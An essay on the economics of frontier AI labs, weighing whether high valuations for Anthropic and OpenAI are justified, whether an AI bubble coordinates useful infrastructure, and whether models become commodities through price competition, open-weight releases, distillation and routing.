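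OpenAI had already lowered its valuation to attract those investors. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*, reported in October that OpenAI was seeking up to $30 billion as a bridge to an IPO. By early November it had raised $11 billion and expected up to $9 billion more. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), which doesn't name its source, says that annualized revenue has not risen for two months and that quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below internal projections. If that is right, 25 times annualized revenue is a high valuation for a company that is losing billions.

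As a rough calculation, suppose investors eventually value Anthropic at 25 times its annual profit, and it keeps 30 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit. To justify a $1.5 trillion valuation, it would need $60 billion of annual profit on $200 billion of revenue, about three times its third-quarter pace. To justify the December 3 price, it would need about $290 billion of revenue. Anthropic would reach $200 billion in less than a year if revenue kept growing 47 percent a quarter, as it did in the third quarter, but would take nearly three years at 10 percent a quarter. The 30 percent margin is the less certain assumption, because competition could keep Anthropic from ever earning it.

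### Can a bubble be useful?

Hobart views high valuations more favorably than most people who call AI a bubble. According to TBPN Digest's *Byrne Hobart* (2025), a summary of an interview he gave that November, he considers the bubble a way to coordinate suppliers. Nvidia can sell more AI chips only if TSMC builds the factories to make them. Labs need those chips to train better models, and the chips are useless without enough electricity. Any of these companies would waste money by expanding alone. If high valuations convince them all that AI will transform the economy, they build more than today's customers need, and the factories, chips and power are ready together when demand arrives.

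The argument extends *Boom*, Hobart's book with Huber, which builds on the economist Carlota Perez's work on bubbles and new technology. Ben Thompson brought up the book in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, where Altman described OpenAI's infrastructure spending as a company-scale bet that the time is right.

Thompson has worried that AI chips wear out or become obsolete too quickly to leave anything useful after a bust, unlike the railways and fiber-optic cables of earlier booms. Hobart answers that power generation takes much longer to plan and build than chips, and that gas turbine makers can hold customers to their contracts even if enthusiasm for AI fades. A bust might leave behind plenty of cheap electricity, which would lower the cost of inference and keep older chips worth running well beyond their accounting life. This works best if the new plants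 supply power where data centers can use it, and if electricity is a large enough part of the cost of running an old chip.

His argument is about whether society ends up with useful capacity, not whether the investors who paid for it get their money back. Companies that share the same optimism may all build at once, but customers may still come later than planned. Suppose a lab leases capacity for $10 billion a year for five years. The capacity brings in $6 billion after other costs in the first year, and this income then grows 30 percent a year. The last column shows what happens if growth starts one year later.

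| Year | Rent | Income | Income, growth a year late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10bn | $6.0bn | $6.0bn |
| 2 | $10bn | $7.8bn | $6.0bn |
| 3 | $10bn | $10.1bn | $7.8bn |
| 4 | $10bn | $13.2bn | $10.1bn |
| 5 | $10bn | $17.1bn | $13.2bn |
| Total | $50bn | $54bn | $43bn |

A one-year delay in demand turns a $4 billion gain into a $7 billion loss, even though demand then grows just as fast. The lab also needs about $10 billion, instead of $6 billion, to cover its early shortfalls. It would have to raise the extra money just as investors were learning that growth had disappointed.

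Hobart worries more about that moment than about the debt itself. After the dot-com crash, he recalls, investors avoided internet companies for years, and Mark Zuckerberg's plan for a social network looked dated in 2004. Zuckerberg could still build Facebook in a dorm room, but training a frontier model costs far more, so progress in AI could stop if large investors stayed away. The coordination that Hobart praises makes this danger worse, because companies that expanded together will also run short of money together.

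He also expects some delay, because large companies like to know which employee is responsible for a mistake, and AI that produces a hundred times as much work makes blame harder to assign. He thinks AI products will win smaller, more tolerant customers first. Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than this would suggest, but mostly from programmers. If other professions adopt AI as slowly as he expects, labs may have to pay for capacity well before they can fill it.

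This autumn was a mild test of his fear, and investors did not abandon AI. Anthropic and its selling shareholders raised $119.5 billion during a sell-off. Anthropic's portion would cover about 20 months of its contractual commitments at the coming year's rate, without using any revenue. OpenAI has less protection if its revenue has really stalled. The $11 billion it raised in November was less than its operating loss in the second quarter alone, so it still needs investors to buy its shares in 2027.

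## Will AI models become commodities?

Anthropic's valuation makes sense only if it can keep a healthy profit margin despite competition. Hobart's argument about capital suggests that Anthropic will have several large competitors, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic or any of them will earn much.

### Hobart's argument from capital

The most valuable American companies once included several oil companies, three carmakers and a few tobacco firms. Hobart observes that today's giants differ more from one another, and that many of them dominate a few categories. His explanation, applied to AI, has four steps:

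1. Low capital needs, combined with strong scale and network effects, tend to leave a market with one dominant company. (A product has network effects if it becomes more useful as more people join, as a social network does.)
2. Heavy capital needs leave room for several companies. Cloud computing, for example, supports three with double-digit market shares.
3. AI needs heavy capital.
4. AI can therefore support several big companies in much the same business.

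The second step depends on what the capital buys. A social network can add a million users at almost no cost, so a leader can take the whole market quickly. A cloud company has to buy servers before it can serve a million new users, and some of them will sign up with a rival while they wait. Spending on capacity therefore gives smaller companies a chance, while spending on development favors the largest company, which can spread the same cost over more customers. AI labs spend heavily on both data centers and training, so their need for capital could either preserve competition or reduce it.

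In *How will OpenAI compete?*, an essay from February 2026, Evans describes how rising training costs could reduce the number of companies making the most advanced AI models. Each generation of airliners and computer chips was harder and more expensive to develop than the last. Dozens of companies once worked at the cutting edge of these industries, but now only Boeing and Airbus make large airliners and only TSMC makes the most advanced chips. The same could happen in AI if training costs keep rising faster than sales.

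So far Hobart's conclusion fits the facts better. Evans counted about half a dozen organizations with roughly equal frontier models. In October, Meta joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the frontier with Muse Wonder, according to *Edition 15* of Patience's AI newsletter (2026).

Hobart says that labs are known for their best model or their cheapest good-enough one. This suggests that labs could split the market, with one selling the best model and another selling a good-enough one at the lowest price, at least until a rival's next release. A lab with neither advantage would struggle.

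### Why several labs can coexist and still lose money

An invented example, not Hobart's, shows why room for several labs doesn't guarantee them a profit. Suppose the price per unit is 100 minus the labs' total output, so if they sell 60 units in total, the price is 40. Each unit costs 10 in inference, each lab spends 600 on training, and all the models are identical.

If the labs compete on price, any of them can win every customer by charging slightly less than the rest, so they undercut one another until the price reaches 10. That price leaves nothing to pay for training, so each lab loses 600. The result is the same with two labs as with ten. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox.

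Now suppose each lab has to order its computing capacity in advance and then sells everything it can produce. If there are two labs, one lab's profit before training is:

profit = (90 − own output − rival's output) × own output

The lab earns the most by producing half of 90 minus its rival's output, that is, (90 − rival's output) ÷ 2. Both labs are doing that when each produces 30. The price is then 40, and each lab earns 30 × 30 = 900, or 300 after paying for training. With more labs, each produces 90 ÷ (number of labs + 1).

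| Labs | Price | Gross margin | Each lab's profit before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 82% | 2,025 | 1,425 |
| 2 | 40 | 75% | 900 | 300 |
| 3 | 32.5 | 69% | 506 | −94 |
| 4 | 28 | 64% | 324 | −276 |

If training costs 600, only two labs can cover it. With three, each loses money despite a gross margin of 69 percent. If training cost 1,200, only one lab could survive.

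An unprofitable third lab would normally leave the market, but a rich parent company might keep it going. Evans notes that some companies building frontier models will use them to improve other, more distinctive products. Google, for example, can recover the cost of a model through its search and office software. If such a company accepts a loss of 94 on its model, the two independent labs also lose 94 each.

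The labs are probably closer to the capacity case today, because computing power is scarce and they order much of it years ahead. SemiAnalysis expects scarcity to keep the labs' margins high. If supply catches up with demand, a lab with idle machines will gain from any sale priced above the cost of inference, and price competition will become much more likely.

Airlines have had this problem for decades. Planes are expensive, yet many airlines fly the same routes and many passengers choose the cheapest ticket. In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur point out that airlines' net margins are typically 2 to 4 percent, often too low to justify the capital invested. The essay compares AI with six capital-intensive industries: railroads, electricity, telecoms, cloud computing, chip manufacturing and aviation.

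Hobart's cloud example is less reassuring for investors because only cloud computing and chip manufacturing escaped thin margins. By Narayanan and Kapur's account, cloud companies escaped them by making it hard for customers to leave. They charge for moving data out, sell services that are hard to replace, and sign customers to spending commitments. TSMC became nearly the only supplier of the most advanced chips. An AI lab that wants a cloud company's profits will need a similar advantage.

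### How hard is it to change models?

A switching cost is what a customer loses in money, time or quality by changing supplier. Narayanan and Kapur think it is minimal for anyone who buys a model through an API. Routing tools already let developers send the same request to different labs, and published benchmarks show that the leading models perform similarly. The labs also have similar costs and can serve customers anywhere. These conditions are close to those of the Bertrand paradox, so Narayanan and Kapur expect the price of inference to fall toward the cost of producing a token.

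They also argue that higher volume can't make such a business viable. By their calculation, with a net margin of 5 percent, recovering $4 trillion to $8 trillion of infrastructure investment over five years would take $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year. But this seems to count the investment twice, because net margin is normally what remains after a company has subtracted each year's share of the cost of its buildings and machines. Spread over five years, the investment costs $0.8 trillion to $1.6 trillion a year. If that were half of revenue, the industry would need about $1.6 trillion to $3.2 trillion a year, which is still enormous but a tenth of their estimate.

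Evans reaches a similar view of models in *Ways to think about token pricing*, published in July. He finds mobile data a better comparison than the fiber-optic boom because mobile operators, like AI companies, have to keep adding equipment as use grows. Mobile traffic has risen by several orders of magnitude in 20 years, and the industry collects about $1 trillion a year. Yet its share prices have stayed flat, and companies that built services on top of the networks captured the value. Evans says analogies can't predict the outcome for AI, but he argues that models will become commodity infrastructure unless some force, such as a network effect or a lasting technical lead, prevents it.

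Evans also thinks users have weak ties to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's data, 80 percent of users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, an average of under three a day. ChatGPT's memory of past conversations may make people reluctant to leave, but it isn't a network effect because it doesn't make the product more useful to anyone else. Evans expects Google and Meta to exploit these weak ties, since they can offer a similar chatbot to their billions of existing users.

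Narayanan and Kapur are more optimistic about the labs than about the models. A company that gives an AI agent its documents, procedures and years of history would find the agent hard to replace, even if it could easily replace the model underneath. Anthropic's Claude Tag, launched in June, is an early attempt to sell something like a digital worker. People may also grow attached to a model's manner. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users protested until the company restored it. Buyers of work such as legal advice, which is hard to judge even afterwards, may also stay with a supplier they trust.

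Narayanan and Kapur therefore disagree with Evans mostly about who will sell the products. Evans expects thousands of companies to invent them and doubts that a chatbot is the right starting point. Narayanan and Kapur think the labs can build many of them, though Microsoft and Google already have the business customers and can include AI in software those customers buy anyway.

Claude Code is the best evidence that a lab can create switching costs. According to PitchBook's analyst note *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), it has 54 percent of enterprise coding. PitchBook says customers have built it so deeply into their compliance rules and systems for testing and releasing software that they would not replace it even if a rival had a better model. PitchBook estimates that a benchmark lead has a half-life of six to twelve months and expects switching costs to last longer.

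That confidence is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's slowdown in the third quarter. Mowshowitz blames much of the slowdown on unpopular models, and if he is right, the tool did not fully protect Anthropic from a weak release. Anthropic also doesn't control all its customer relationships. According to the headline of Latent Space's *Anthropic files for $2T IPO in 2 weeks*, 48 percent of its revenue comes through cloud partners. Customers who buy through those partners may already be able to buy a competing model on the same bill.

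### Falling prices and open weights

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen sharply. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) cites figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz for models about as good as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. A million tokens cost $60 in 2021 and six cents in 2024, a tenfold fall each year. The research group Epoch AI puts the usual fall at about 13-fold a year.

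Falling prices don't necessarily hurt a lab. If the cost of inference falls at the same rate, the percentage margin stays the same, and customers may buy so many more tokens that total profit rises. A lab is in danger when rivals force prices down faster than costs fall, or when customers find that last year's models are good enough.

Recent data from Ramp, which issues corporate cards and tracks business spending, are less favorable to the labs. Tunguz (2026), in *A Change in AI Strategy*, reports that token use rose 50 percent between July and early October while prices fell 41 percent. Together, these changes imply that spending fell about 12 percent (1.5 × 0.59). Use would have had to rise 69 percent to keep spending level. Prices probably fell partly because companies moved to smaller models, as frontier models' share of tokens dropped from 53 percent in August to the mid-40s.

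Tunguz, a venture investor, concludes that models may just have become commodities and that labs should compete for volume. His main example is OpenAI, which cut the price of its Luna model by more than 80 percent. He writes that OpenAI surged toward annualized revenue of about $70 billion, but Patience reports that the true figure was closer to $50 billion. The price cut may have increased OpenAI's usage, but the evidence that it increased revenue by much is weak.

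Open-weight models add to the pressure. Their developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, so anyone with suitable machines can run them without paying the developer for each token. Chinese companies now lead in this area. All four 2026 releases on a timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) came from the Chinese labs Zhipu and Moonshot AI.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July, came close to the best American models and beat them on some tests. *The Layer War* (Winnerman, 2026) reports that it ranked first in six of seven categories on a leaderboard for building websites and app interfaces, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It cost roughly half as much per task as the best American models. The same month, SpaceX released Grok 4.5 at less than half the price of Claude Opus 4.8, according to Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment*.

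A model whose weights are free still costs money to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs a lot of hardware. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens for it, the same price that *AI Models Are the New Rebar* (Dubach, 2026) lists for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The biggest savings come from smaller models. Dubach found that Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-35B matched Sonnet 4.5 on selected benchmarks for 10 cents per million input tokens, about 97 percent less, but those benchmarks may miss weaknesses that a customer would notice in daily work.

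Patience argues that open-weight models can limit what the labs charge even if few customers use them. A company negotiating with Anthropic can ask for a discount and credibly threaten to run an open model instead. Some developers can afford to keep releasing open models because they profit elsewhere. Meta followed Muse Wonder with Muse Spark Open, an open-weight model that runs on two desktop computers, and Patience notes that Meta makes no money directly from it. Strategists call this commoditizing the complement, which means making a product cheap to increase demand for something the company sells alongside it. For instance, cheaper models could help Nvidia sell more chips.

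Competitors can also copy some of a model's ability through distillation. They send a strong model many questions, collect its answers and train their own model to produce similar ones. Distillation costs a fraction as much as training a new frontier model, according to *Unit economics vs. the singularity*, an essay on AI pricing. At the hypothetical lab's price of $10 per million tokens, a rival could buy 10 billion tokens of answers for $100,000, while the lab spent $500 million on training. The rival would still need a capable model to start from and computing power to train it. Its model would also come out later than the one it copied, so distillation hurts a lab most when progress is slow and customers can wait.

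### What the best model is still worth

Some customers still pay for more expensive models. Anthropic's revenue grew by nearly half in the third quarter, even though SpaceX, Meta and Moonshot had released cheaper competitors in July. Frontier models still process more than two-fifths of the tokens in Ramp's data and probably account for a larger share of spending. If they cost five times as much per token as other models, 45 percent of tokens would account for 80 percent of spending.

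Some of this spending is careless. A consultant told Axios about a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. But a better model can easily be worth its price when mistakes are expensive. If a programmer whose time costs $100 an hour saves an hour by spending an extra $20 on tokens, the better model saves $80 overall.

In the invented market, a lab's profit depends on the size of its lead. If anyone can run an open-weight model for 10 a unit, and customers value each unit from the best lab at 15 more, that lab can charge just under 25 and sell 75 units. It earns about 1,125, which leaves 525 after training costs. If its lead shrinks and customers value each unit at only 5 more, it can charge 15 and sell 85 units, earning 425. It then loses 175 after training costs, even though its model is still the best available. If another lab catches up completely, price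 competition could eliminate the premium.

Nicolas thinks critics make too much of falling prices because, although any particular model soon becomes cheap, a lab can prosper by always having the next one. He also points out that email and the web run on free standards and still support hugely profitable companies. That comparison is better evidence that AI will be profitable than that the labs will be, because the companies that made those profits mostly didn't invent the standards. A lab also has to pay for every new training run to stay ahead, so it can succeed in staying ahead and still earn a poor return.

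### Many models and a router

Hobart's forecast is less favorable to general-purpose models than his argument from capital might suggest. In the interview summarized by TBPN Digest, he doubts that the world needs 50 of them near the frontier. He expects many kinds of specialized models instead, such as one trained only on the programming language Rust or one that approximates a single expert's judgment. An orchestration layer, or router, would assign each part of a job to a model. In a merger between a French and an American company, for example, an agent that knows French tax law might negotiate with one that knows American tax law.

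Narrow models may need much less capital than frontier ones, so many more companies could afford to make them. Hobart's two ideas are compatible if a few large labs supply general models and many smaller firms supply specialized ones. The labs would then risk losing too much of the profitable work to the specialists.

Routing is already common, though mainly among general models so far. Patience reports that Google's Gemini agent chooses between Gemini and Anthropic's Claude based on quality and cost, and Microsoft has released a small model that directs requests. Tunguz gives an example closer to Hobart's specialists, TypeSafe's Jev, which makes simple decisions such as where to send a request. It costs 4 cents per million input tokens, about 75 times less than a standard language model.

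Suppose a company buys 100 million tokens a month from a frontier lab at $10 per million, or $1,000 in total. It then installs a router that sends 60 percent of the work to a model costing $1 per million. The bill falls to $460, of which the frontier lab gets $400. The company would have to use two and a half times as many tokens, split the same way, for the lab to earn $1,000 again.

The lab may still do well on the remaining 40 percent if no other model can handle that work. If another lab's model can, the router makes it easy to compare the two on every request and pick the cheaper one. Evans imagines an extreme version in which dozens of routers hold real-time auctions for each task among hundreds of low-margin suppliers. Such auctions would push AI toward the price competition in which every lab loses what it spent on training.

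A lab that owns the router is in a much better position. Patience argues that whoever chooses the model for a business owns the relationship with that customer. Tunguz adds that the owner can charge a fee on other companies' models, learn which ones perform best on which tasks, and use that information to train its own. OpenAI has agreed to resell open-weight models through Baseten, a company that runs models for other businesses, and Elon Musk has said that Grok's bot will use whichever model suits the task. These moves make sense for a lab that expects to lose some requests to other companies' models.

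But a lab that runs a router has a reason to favor its own models, and large customers will probably notice if it does. They could choose an independent router or build their own. Google's willingness to send work to Claude may help it win their trust, and because Google owns part of Anthropic, it shares in the value of the work it sends there.
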